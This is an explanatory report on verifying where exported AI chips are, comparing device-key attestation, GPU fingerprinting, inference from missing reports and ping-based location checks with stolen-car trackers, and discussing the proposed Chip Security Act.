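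Current AI chips offer less than this. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, which stops the operator of a rented machine from reading the customer's data. The export problem is closer to this case than to car theft, because the distrusted party again has the hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks and basic physical attacks among the threats the feature covers, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. Cloud customers can probably accept that limit, since a large cloud company has little to gain from dismantling its own GPUs to spy on a customer, but a smuggler with thousands of chips has a stronger motive to attack the hardware.

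Cost still restrains a holder of this kind, because each chip has its own key and breaking into one does not expose the others' keys. A company diverting ten thousand chips might have to repeat a delicate job ten thousand times, although practice would probably make it cheaper. An inspector might also notice damage that no sensor had reported, which would worry a covertly adversarial holder but not an openly adversarial one.

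### From a database entry to a device key

A working tracker can still mislead if it is separated from the object it is meant to track. A LoJack unit was tied to a particular car only by its installation and by an entry pairing its serial number with the car's VIN. If someone removed the unit, the entry would stay the same and the police would follow the signal to the unit instead of the car.

A mobile phone contains a unique number, the IMEI, which it sends to the network when it registers. The network rejects the phone if the number is on a list of stolen phones. IAPS gives this as an example of remote attestation, in which a device provides information about itself that a distant party can trust. The number alone is weak evidence because anyone who learns it can repeat it. A device key is better because a chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it.

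At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a pair of mathematically related numbers: a private key *k*, which stays inside the chip, and a public key *K*, which anyone may know. The chip uses *k* to sign messages. Anyone with *K* can check a signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that *K* belongs to a genuine chip with a particular identity. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a key fused onto the GPU, which the verifier can check through a protected part of the chip called the root of trust.

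A verifier needs a reason to believe the certificate. For its network switch trays, which connect servers, Nvidia uses a chain of certificates. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, and the facility's authority certifies individual devices. A verifier who trusts the root can check every link down to the device.

Other chipmakers use factory keys. Erik Wood, a director at the German chipmaker Infineon, told Semiconductor Engineering that the company installs one as proof that a chip came from Infineon. In 2020 Wood studied what it would take to embed location tracking, using isolated secure rooms for final programming and testing. This would have raised the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5, so the company relied on the chip's own security instead.

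Factory installation gives chips an advantage over cars. A motorist had to agree to have LoJack installed and bring in the car, whereas a chip already has its key when it reaches the operator. The operator needs to cooperate only later, when the verifier requests a response from the chip.

To get one, the verifier sends a challenge, a random number *N* that it has never used before. The chip prepares a report *R* on its own state and signs the two together. In simplified form, with ‖ meaning "joined to", the signature is

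*S* = Sign(*k*, *N* ‖ *R*).

The chip returns the report *R* and the signature *S*, and the verifier uses the key *K* to check that the signature matches both the report and the challenge *N*. A recorded reply from an earlier challenge would fail this check because it contains a different *N*.

An attestation adds a report to the proof of identity. The report contains measurements, which are short mathematical summaries of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and settings, and the verifier compares them with reference values from the manufacturer. If they match, the verifier can conclude that the reply came from a device whose key the manufacturer certified, running approved firmware in an expected configuration. Nvidia's GPUs also check the firmware at start-up and run it only if Nvidia has signed it.

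Attestation leaves out much of what an export-control agency wants to know. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that it does not show where a machine is. It also does not reveal who owns the chip. Because the measurements mainly cover firmware and settings, a good report does not prove that nobody has opened the package.

### The operator's computer and the chip registry

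Most AI chips are too specialised to run the network protocol that a location check requires, so the server's central processor (CPU) has to run it for them, according to IAPS. In Intel's description of the process, the Nvidia driver, which runs on the same server as the GPU, supplies the GPU's evidence. Intel's own attestation service forwards that evidence to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a signed result.

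Every reply therefore passes through a host computer that belongs to the monitored party. IAPS wants the CPU only to relay messages that the AI chip has signed, and wants designers to ensure that the CPU cannot copy the chip's credentials or use them from a distance. If the CPU changes a signed message, the signature no longer matches and the verifier rejects the message. But the host can still delay or withhold messages. IAPS adds that newer products with the CPU and GPU in one unit are more secure, because the two cannot be far apart.

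The operator also has to let the challenge through the data centre's firewall, which typically blocks the outside messages that a location check needs. IAPS would have chip owners configure their networks to admit these messages. The motorist also has to cooperate, by carrying a driver tag and taking the control centre's calls, but unlike the operator, the motorist benefits from helping.

Nvidia's commercial software also depends on the customer's willingness to install it. The company offers data centres a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on the host sends data to Nvidia's cloud and attestation confirms the integrity of the GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes a company statement about a monitoring program that customers install themselves. An Nvidia official said the location feature would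 come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and that the company was examining options for the older chips. Voluntary installation suits operators who want to monitor their own chips, but those with something to hide can decline unless a law or the terms of sale require the software.

Once the verifier has a valid reply, it can use a chip registry to look up the chip's owner and declared location. For example, the certificate might identify a chip whose registry entry names a company in Malaysia as the purchaser and a data centre near Kuala Lumpur as the declared location. The verifier can then compare that location with a separate measurement. Without the registry, the verifier would know only that some genuine chip had replied.

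The registry has the same weakness as the car system, since an entry can be out of date even when the key is sound. Police could still recover a car listed under a previous owner's name, but an export-control agency needs to know who has the chip now. IAPS would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, but an owner who sells chips to a smuggler is unlikely to report the sale. A location check may expose the discrepancy if the chips go abroad, but if they go to a forbidden user in the same country, the key, firmware and country will all still be correct, and only an inspection or a tip-off is likely to reveal the change.

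The registry also needs entries for retired chips. Maarten Bron, a managing director at the test-equipment company Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone could in theory use identifiers taken from a decommissioned chip to impersonate it. If the registry recorded retirements, a reply in that chip's name would at least look suspicious.

### Recognising the chip by its physical fingerprint

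Someone with physical access to a working chip may also be able to extract its key. Another machine could then send valid replies in the chip's place, and those replies would no longer show where the chip is, just as a LoJack unit removed from a car no longer shows where the car is. In a workshop paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying the GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key.

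Two GPUs of the same model are never identical, because manufacturing leaves small differences that affect how they run. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues, 2022) used these differences to recognise devices through a web browser. Earlier browser fingerprinting could not distinguish devices with the same hardware and software. *DRAWNAPART* gave the GPU small drawing tasks and timed them to detect speed differences among its processing units. This threatens web users' privacy because a site could use it to track them, but the ability to tell apart GPUs of the same model could also help a chip verifier.

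Tee and Happel's system has two phases. Before a chip is sold, someone runs a fingerprinting program on it and records the results. After the sale, a trusted server periodically sends the chip a request to run the program again. If the new fingerprint matches the record, the server treats the reply as coming from the original chip and uses the response time to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

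The program takes a number called a seed as input and produces a different fingerprint for each seed. If there were only one fingerprint, a holder could save the first answer and would be able to send it again after moving the chip. The server uses each seed only once and keeps the holder from predicting the next one. A seed does the same job as the random number *N* in a key-based challenge, but the server can use only seeds whose results it recorded before the sale.

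The program makes the GPU's many streaming multiprocessors (units that compute in parallel) race to update a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on every multiprocessor tries to read the counter and add one to it. The value a thread reads shows its place in the order, and the order varies from one GPU to another. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits before starting. After many rounds, the program joins the results from all the multiprocessors into one long list of numbers, the fingerprint.

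To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their corresponding numbers:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

A small distance between two fingerprints suggests that they came from the same GPU. The researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud provider, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The researchers matched each check to the nearest registered fingerprint, and repeated the analysis with different splits of the runs.

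A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Fingerprints from the same GPU were usually similar, but occasionally one differed considerably from the rest. Using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

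These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than real verification. The right GPU was always among the 24 candidates, so choosing the nearest match was enough. A real verifier would also have to reject a chip that was not on the list, which requires setting a maximum distance for a match. In one round of checks on 100,000 chips, an error rate of 1.2% would give about 1,200 wrong results. Repeated runs would remove many of these errors, but a larger population would also contain more GPUs with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel expect that telling more GPUs apart would require more fingerprints at both stages.

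Registration would take time too. A weekly check for five years needs 260 unused seeds. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds, so at eight runs per seed, registration would occupy each GPU for about an hour and forty minutes before sale. That seems acceptable for such expensive hardware, but the seeds would eventually run out, whereas a device key works for any number of challenges.

Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays stable through transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use. If it drifts, an honest operator's chip could fail its check. They suggest modelling the changes or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions. The running time also has to be consistent, since any unexplained variation makes the distance estimate less certain.

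Security is harder to establish than accuracy. The method fails if a holder can produce the right fingerprint in time without using the registered chip. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish the internal details of its GPUs. They say proving it secure would probably take repeated rounds of attack and improvement. They also propose having many different fingerprinting programs, so that a holder who had defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one. But the verifier would need a record of each chip's response to the new program, so someone would have to run that program on the chips before they were sold and keep it secret afterwards.

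Alpay and Alpay studied stability more closely, for customers who suspect a cloud provider of substituting a different GPU. Their program maps a chip by timing how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of memory. They tested five rented GPUs. On one of them, an RTX 5090 under full load, they took 358 readings over six hours, and every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. But six hours is a small part of a data-centre chip's life, and Tee and Happel's objection about saved answers applies to a map that never changes.

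The maps also separated the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. This was easier than telling 24 H200s apart, because the two products have different numbers of multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that the approach can distinguish chips of the same model. They recommend their certificate for cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof, because whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program or cut the power.

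## Disconnection and what a missing report shows

Even a chip with an uncompromised device key and approved firmware sends nothing once its holder cuts its power or network connection. What a verifier can conclude from the missing report depends on whether one was due.

The original LoJack unit sent no signal until police activated it, so nobody could tell from its silence whether the car was safe at home, the car had been stolen but not yet reported, or the unit had stopped working years earlier. Silence was informative only after a theft report, when police expected a signal. Even then, the car might be outside the coverage area.

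When a tracker reports at set times, a missed report shows that something has changed. In a car, regular reports use battery power and build up a record of where an honest owner has been. Both problems are smaller in a data centre, where power is plentiful and a server that stays in one building has little movement to record.

Not every chip proposal involves regular check-ins, though. The strictest option in the Chip Security Act would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. If that were the only report, a verifier could infer nothing from a year of silence afterwards. IAPS counts both chips that never report and chips that stop reporting as suspicious. To apply both criteria, a verifier needs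 a deadline for the first report and an interval for later ones. The deadline may matter more, since a buyer who forwards servers straight to China might never connect them at the declared site.

### When a car loses power or signal

Car trackers often lose contact, and manufacturers deal with this in several ways. The simplest is a separate power supply. Tracker's *S5 Plus*, a current British unit, has a backup battery, as the original LoJack did, and sends an alert when someone disconnects the car's battery. Without the backup, the unit would shut down before it could report the disconnection.

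A disconnection alert may mean that a thief or a mechanic has disconnected the battery, so Global Telemetrics contacts the owner to check. If the battery is only running low, the owner gets a notification through an app. Because this warning is sent before the power fails, it can explain why the tracker later stops reporting.

A tracker can lose its signal even when it still has power. Most GPS trackers need a clear view of the sky, and LoJack advertised that police could follow its radio signal into underground car parks and warehouses, where GPS might fail. Tracker combines GPS and the mobile network with VHF radio and a mesh network, and says police can find vehicles inside metal containers. A second channel makes a complete loss of contact less likely. If two channels each failed on one day in twenty, independently of each other, both would fail on only one day in 400. In practice they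 would fail together more often than that, because a thick concrete roof weakens every radio signal to some degree.

Jamming, which means drowning out a signal with radio noise, is a known problem for vehicle trackers. US federal law bans the sale and use of jammers, and Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act makes deliberate interference with radio signals an offence. The industry's main answer has been to add a second channel. Neither the laws nor a second channel would help much with AI chips. An operator that disconnects its own network cable breaks no jamming law, because it isn't interfering with anyone's signals, and any second channel would also have to leave a building that the operator controls. The operator would have to stay in contact only if an export rule or a contract required it.

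The last safeguard needs no message from the car. The tracking company's server records the time of each check-in and alerts staff when one is overdue. The holder can defeat a tamper alarm by blocking its message, but blocking check-ins triggers this alert. It is hard to decide how long the server should wait. If a unit reports every hour, an alert after one missed report will produce false alarms whenever cars are parked in basements, but waiting for twelve gives a thief half a day before staff are alerted.

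Honest owners also cause missing signals through neglect. A driver tag raises the alarm when its signal does not arrive, and LoJack says that a low tag battery, which needs replacing every six to twelve months, is a common cause of false calls from its version. Some trackers send no signal from the first day because the owner has not set them up. Chubb's *Car Insurance* warns customers that a system from Jaguar Land Rover will not work until they have followed the instructions in an email, downloaded an app and set a password. An owner who skips these steps may believe the car has a working tracker and learn otherwise only after a theft.

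### Honest reasons for a silent chip

The overdue alert is the part of this arrangement best suited to AI chips, because an operator cannot prevent it by controlling the network. But chips stop reporting for more reasons than cars do, and they stay out of contact for longer.

A new chip has no power while it is on a pallet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that delay-based checks, which time a chip's replies to a distant server, give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A buyer whose building is behind schedule could keep thousands of chips in a warehouse for months, and from a distance they would look the same as chips on their way to a smuggler. Chips also stop reporting after installation when servers are sent for repair or scrapped, and a routine change to firewall settings can stop reports from a whole data centre.

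Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning that their operators have physically separated them from the internet, usually to protect secret or valuable data. Their chips will not respond to location checks, even if they are running at full capacity in the right place.

| Why the chip is silent | How long it may last | What could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| In transit or storage | Until installation | Shipping records, a visit to the warehouse |
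| Under repair | Until the chip returns to service | Notice from the operator |
| Network fault or firewall setting | Until staff correct it | A later check-in from the same place |
| Resale | Until the new owner connects it | Notice naming the new owner |
| Retirement | For good | Notice, with proof of disposal |
| Air-gapped site | For good | Regular on-site audits |

A smuggler's chips could stop reporting for as long as any of these. Coastguards have a similar problem with ships whose crews switch off their transponders, sometimes for good reasons.

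### How much a silence proves

A worked example shows how far silence can narrow a search. All of its figures are invented.

Suppose that exporters have sold 1,000,000 chips abroad, that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and that none of the diverted chips reports. Of the other 990,000, 2% are silent on a given day for honest reasons. That makes 19,800 honest silences and 29,800 silent chips in all. The share of silent chips that smugglers have diverted is

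10,000 ÷ 29,800 ≈ 34%.

A verifier who accused the holder of every silent chip would be wrong about two times in three. But a single day's silence still raises the probability of diversion from 1% to 34%.

Waiting improves the odds, because most honest silences end. If only 0.1% of honest chips stay silent for a whole month, 990 of them remain alongside the 10,000 diverted ones, and the share rises to about 91%. In general, if *d* is the fraction of all chips that smugglers have diverted and *s* is the fraction of honest chips that are silent, the share is

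*d* ÷ (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*).

For a dormant tracker, *s* is 1, because every honest unit is silent too. The formula then gives *d*, so the silence adds no information.

The result also depends heavily on how much smuggling there is, which the verifier does not know.

| Diverted chips, out of 1,000,000 | Silent for a day (*s* = 2%) | Silent for a month (*s* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34% | 91% |
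| 1,000 | 5% | 50% |

If the rule worked and smuggling fell by 90%, a missing report would be much weaker evidence of smuggling than before. Investigators would spend more of their time on broken servers and might wrongly conclude that the system had stopped being useful.

The largest burst of diversion alleged in the Super Micro case lasted only a few weeks, so a verifier that waited a month before asking questions might not have started until the shipments were nearly over.

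Notices from operators can also help distinguish diverted chips from honest silences, without the wait. If operators gave advance notice of nine in ten honest silences in the example, only 1,980 of those would remain unexplained, and diverted chips would account for about 83% of all unexplained silences on the first day. This assumes that smugglers file no notices. Some probably would, so the verifier would have to check a sample of the notices.

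Waiting doesn't help with isolated sites, because their chips stay offline. Suppose another 1% of the honest chips, or 9,900, are in air-gapped data centres that nobody has told the verifier about. After a month, 10,890 honest chips would have failed to report instead of 990, and the share of diverted chips among those not reporting would drop from 91% to about 48%. A fairly small number of undeclared sites would undo most of the benefit of waiting a month.

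The example treats each chip separately, but in practice chips often go silent in groups. Chips in one building lose their connection together, so a few dozen outages might explain thousands of innocent silences, and a verifier could resolve each outage with a phone call. Smugglers also move chips in batches. IAPS suggests that regulators would probably prefer to monitor groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. A consignment of 2,000 chips that have never checked in deserves more attention than 2,000 silent chips scattered across a hundred established data centres.

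### What the proposals ask for

IAPS would require owners to report when they resell or decommission chips, which would account for many chips that are legitimately offline. The proposal would also have the verifier compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. IAPS proposes this for readings that arrive, but repeating checks over time also makes sense when readings are missing. Most attempts to knock the verifier's servers offline last only hours, according to IAPS, so repeated checks would prevent such an attack from making thousands of operators look guilty.

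The Chip Security Act would give some missing reports legal consequences. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to write a rule under which BIS must be notified whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip "has not been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule must allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. The length of that grace period will matter a great deal, because one day would give BIS something like the 34% in the example, with many honest faults, while a month would give it something like the 91%, with the delay.

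Isolated sites could also comply through periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination. The committee's text lists these among several acceptable kinds of mechanism, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, presents such audits as protection for offline deployments, including air-gapped data centres. Newsroom America reports that the bill as drafted would also accept attestations from companies. An attestation here is presumably a company's own statement, not backed by a device key, so it is only as reliable as the company.

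For a chip in an air-gapped building, the auditor's visit is the check-in. If visits are a year apart, a chip could be missing for almost a year before anyone noticed. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not require visits to be unannounced, and that an operator with notice could rearrange the site beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise and had not researched the bill deeply, but the objection is a good one, because the replica servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly set out for auditors whose visit the accused were expecting.

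Audits also cost far more than pings. Avellar calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Remote video is cheaper but easier to fake. Using pings to check connected data centres automatically could give inspectors more time for the sites that pings can't reach.

The verifier also needs a chip registry to know which chips are overdue. The committee's text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to. Rehman thinks the text should require it. If the department left the record to the chipmakers, each would know which of its own chips were overdue, and BIS would depend on them to report those chips.

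Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

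### Who has to show what

Police rely on a stolen car's tracker to show where the car is, so if it fails, they lose a lead and the thief benefits. Chip proposals instead require the holder to show that the chip is where it should be, so a failed check counts against the holder.

Supporters describe the reversal as a benefit to industry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips had stayed in authorised locations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that letting owners provide evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted entities could reduce the compliance burden and allow better-targeted export controls. IAPS applies the same logic to slow replies. If the timing of a reply cannot rule out that a chip is in China, further investigation is warranted, even without evidence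 that the chip is there.

There is a fair case for this, because the operator agreed to the export terms when it bought the chips and can find out in an afternoon what a foreign agency might need months to establish. A car thief agreed to nothing and would never supply the evidence. But the reversal is acceptable only if a missing report leads to nothing more than a question. In Avellar's description, verification mechanisms detect violations, investigation follows when there is reason to suspect one, and enforcement follows only if it is confirmed. A prosecutor would still have to prove diversion in the ordinary way, and a 34% chance would be far too low.

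Some proposals would add an automatic penalty. IAPS mentions chips that stop working, or lose some of their capabilities, when nobody can verify their location. To enforce this offline, a chip would need a reliable clock to measure the time since its last successful check. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Under rules like these, an accidental fault could stop a data centre, so IAPS wants such measures only after the location system has been thoroughly validated.

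An honest operator, perhaps a bank or a foreign defence ministry, may keep its most sensitive computing off the internet at a secret site. It has a good reason for every missing report, but it cannot prove this without letting someone in. A bank might accept an auditor bound by confidentiality, and Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no such scheme exists yet. A defence ministry may refuse any outsider, and a video tour would reveal much of what it wants to hide. Under the reversed burden of proof, such an operator would in effect have to choose between keeping its site secret and continuing to receive chips.

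It is best to settle this before the sale. If the buyer declares then that a site is isolated, the exporter and BIS can decide whether to accept audits, ask for some other assurance or refuse the export. If they approve the export, the verifier expects no reports from those chips and does not count them as overdue. An operator who mentions the air gap only after its chips stop reporting has a much weaker claim, because a smuggler would give the same excuse. Some smugglers will also declare isolated sites in advance, so the exemption has to require visits. With visits, I see no reason for an honest isolated site to remain under suspicion for long, unless the operator refuses to let anyone in.

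The reversal is much weaker against a holder who accepts being suspected. An openly adversarial holder, such as a rogue state, can leave the chips disconnected and miss every deadline. The verifier then knows that the chips are overdue but not where they are, and its inspectors cannot enter the country to look. A shell company set up for a single purchase may care just as little about suspicion, because it has no business left to protect by the time anyone asks about the missing reports.

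Even so, an agency can trace a missing report to specific firms. The chip registry names the first buyer, and shipping papers name the firms that handled the goods. Those firms may want to keep trading, so the agency can question them and stop further deliveries to the same network. IAPS expects openly adversarial holders to be affected mainly through higher costs and occasional action against their suppliers. That could matter to a country that needs new chips every year, but it would do little about a large stock that has already arrived.

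A holder that fears suspicion has reason not to disconnect diverted chips, because missing reports would draw attention. To keep the chips without being questioned, it has to make sure that reports keep arriving and that they show the chips somewhere permitted.

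## Measuring location without trusting the device's own report

A diverted chip could pass an identity check from anywhere, because a signature made with a device key proves which chip replied but not where it was. The verifier therefore also needs a measurement of the chip's location, and has to consider who made that measurement.

Brass and Aarne's study for IAPS divides the methods into three kinds. In the first, a device works out its own position and reports it, like the GPS unit in a modern car tracker. In the second, someone infers the device's position from the networks around it, as phone companies do from nearby masts. In the third, delay-based location verification, servers in known places time the device's replies and calculate how far away it could be. CSET calls this method ping-based.

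### Police receivers, satellites and phone masts

With the original LoJack system, police officers located a stolen car by following the direction and strength of the hidden unit's signal. Two bearings taken from different streets would cross near the car. Officers did not have to rely on the unit to report its own position, and they could check the result by seeing whether the car was there.

Police could follow a stolen-vehicle tracker's radio signal only within a few miles of the unit. An AI chip has no radio transmitter. A server can't measure the direction of a message that arrives through the internet, but it can measure how long the message took.

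GPS relies on timing too. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver uses the signal delays to calculate its distance from several satellites. From those distances it works out where it is, usually to within about 3 to 100 metres. Unlike in delay-based verification, the device does the timing and the calculation itself, and the verifier sees only the result.

That is usually acceptable for a car, because it spends much of its time outdoors, where reception is good, and the thief has had little time to interfere.

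Data centres are much less suitable for satellite positioning. Their walls often block satellite signals, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and Brass and Aarne add that the metal and radio interference inside make reception worse. A rooftop antenna would help, but the operator would have to install it and would control the cable between it and the servers.

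The more serious problem is that the operator controls the chips' surroundings. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and an ordinary receiver can mistake fake signals for real ones. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. A car thief would have to bring equipment to do something similar, whereas a data-centre operator decides what equipment surrounds the chips.

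Better satellite signals solve only part of the problem. The encrypted GPS signals are for military use. Receivers that resist false signals typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas, which is unlikely to fit on an AI chip. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers civilian signals that a receiver can authenticate. A later IAPS outline for building a verification system suggests using them at data centres near the borders of restricted countries. The data centres' owners would have to install antennas, and the verifier would still need assurance that the antennas and the chips were in the same place.

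Inferring a position from networks has a similar weakness. A phone company can usually locate a handset in a town to within about 50 to 500 metres by combining signal strengths with the known positions of its masts, but an AI chip would need an antenna to be located this way. A verifier could instead look up the chip's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, in databases that link addresses to places. But the operator chooses how its machines connect. Many honest companies route the traffic of several offices through one gateway, so the address may show where the traffic joins the public internet rather than where the machine is.

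| | Police homing | GPS | Nearby networks | Timed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Police | The device | The device or a network company | Landmark servers |
| Result | The car itself | A point, to 3–100 m | An area, to 50–500 m with phone masts in towns | An area, to 10–1,000 km |
| Radio hardware in the device | Transmitter | Receiver | Usually an antenna | None |
| What the holder controls | Little, if in a hurry | The signals around the receiver | The connection | The connection |

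Brass and Aarne think GPS or phone masts might be good enough for a company with little to gain from cheating and much to lose. Against smugglers, they recommend timing the chip's replies, even though this gives by far the least precise location.

### How a timed check works

The equipment outside the data centre consists of landmark servers, which are ordinary computers in known places. The verifier can rent them from cloud companies. The later IAPS outline describes a check that runs roughly as follows:

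1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, with the host computer relaying its messages. Each side proves its identity with a certificate.
2. That server passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be.
3. Each landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and notes the time. The chip signs the challenge and returns it, and the landmark notes the time again. The difference is the *round-trip time*.
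4. Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the smallest result.
5. It halves that result to estimate the one-way time.
6. It converts the one-way time into a maximum distance.
7. The landmarks combine their distances to find the area where the chip could be.

The landmark times the exchange with its own clock, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip's clock or anything the chip reports about its position. The chip sends only a signed reply, which it cannot prepare early because each challenge is new.

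Landmarks keep the smallest time because almost everything that goes wrong on a network makes messages slower. Congestion, a busy router or a detour can add delay, but none can make a signal travel faster than the cable allows. The quickest of 20 replies therefore contains the least irrelevant delay and gives the tightest limit on distance, while an average would include the extra delay from every reply.

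Halving the round-trip time never makes the distance limit too small, even when the signal takes longer in one direction than the other, as it often does on the internet. Suppose the chip is *d* kilometres away and signals travel at most 200 kilometres per millisecond. Each leg then takes at least *d* ÷ 200 milliseconds, so half the total is also at least *d* ÷ 200. Unequal legs can make the limit looser than necessary, and more complex methods can correct for some of this.

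The figure of 200 comes from the speed of light in fibre-optic cable, about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If *T* is the one-way time in milliseconds and *D* the maximum distance in kilometres, then

*D* = *T* × 200.

If a chip's one-way time is 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because its message may have taken an indirect route or waited in a queue. Time the chip spends preparing its reply also raises the limit. If signing takes an extra millisecond, half of that is added to the one-way time, *T*, and the limit grows by 100 kilometres.

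Preparation time is a particular problem for the physical fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose. A 1% variation in their program's 2.9-second run would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 kilometres. A key-based reply is much quicker to prepare, so it leaves less room for such errors.

### Tokyo and Shanghai, measured from Osaka

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with two invented Japanese companies and real internet timings. Both companies buy a controlled AI chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The first company installs its chip in central Tokyo. One-way messages between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka take 4.665 milliseconds on average, so

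*D* = 4.665 × 200 = 933 km.

The nearest part of China, a strip of land beside the Russian and North Korean borders, is roughly 950 kilometres from Osaka, so the limit narrowly rules out the whole country. The chip could still be outside Tokyo, or even outside Japan, because Tokyo is only about 400 kilometres from Osaka and the circle also includes South Korea and part of North Korea. Brass and Aarne consider a North Korean location extremely unlikely, because the country's internet connections are so poor that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

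A second landmark can reduce the area, since the chip has to lie inside both circles. If a server in Sapporo, in northern Japan, set a limit of 1,200 kilometres, for example, the two results together would exclude Seoul, which is inside the Osaka circle but about 1,360 kilometres from Sapporo.

The second company resells its chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The average one-way time from there to Osaka is 24.24 milliseconds, so

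*D* = 24.24 × 200 = 4,848 km.

Shanghai is actually about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. The calculated circle covers most of China, but it also covers all of Japan, both Koreas and the Philippines. The timing therefore does not rule out that the chip is in China, but it does not prove it either. Brass and Aarne consider the failure to rule out China enough to justify an investigation.

A timed reply can show that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away, because a nearby chip on a bad connection also replies slowly. This is the biggest difference between timed replies and homing on a stolen car. Export officials can accept this limitation because they do not have to find every chip from a distance.

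### Slow networks and stricter limits

The maximum possible distance to the chip grows in proportion to the delay. At a one-way time of 100 milliseconds it reaches 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth. If a holder deliberately slowed the replies, the result could be a suspiciously large area, as AI Frontiers points out, and that might attract regulators' attention. The verifier can set a maximum time in advance and treat any chip that takes longer to reply as unconfirmed.

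But ordinary networks can produce equally poor results. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to a website in New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It covered 11,050 kilometres, although the two cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. In another of their examples, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul. A landmark that used the Shanghai connection would get a limit of more than 35,000 kilometres, which would not rule out any place on Earth.

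These examples are reasons to place landmarks near the chips and on good connections. They also show why a single worldwide threshold would work badly. In a country with little internet infrastructure, messages between an operator's chips and a server in the same country may travel abroad and back, which would make the chips look further away than they are.

There is a further choice to make about speed. Some links carry signals faster than fibre does, so a limit based on fibre is not absolute. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and a limit based on that speed holds whatever route the message takes. It is the safer assumption for the verifier, but honest operators pay for it. With the stricter speed, the Tokyo chip's limit becomes

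*D* = 4.665 × 300 ≈ 1,400 km,

which reaches Shanghai. The chip has not moved and its connection is no worse, but it now fails the check. To clear it, the Osaka server would need a one-way time under about 3.2 milliseconds. A landmark in Tokyo would also solve the problem, because messages can cross a city in well under a millisecond.

After a moderate amount of experimenting with real timings, Brass and Aarne think the stricter speed might fail honest chips in more than half of cases. In the invented fleet used earlier to interpret missing reports, with 990,000 honest chips and 10,000 diverted ones, failing half of the honest chips would produce 495,000 false alarms. Even if every diverted chip failed, they would make up only about 2% of the failures. A failed check would then be almost worthless as a lead, so the stricter speed is practical only with many more landmarks or better calibration.

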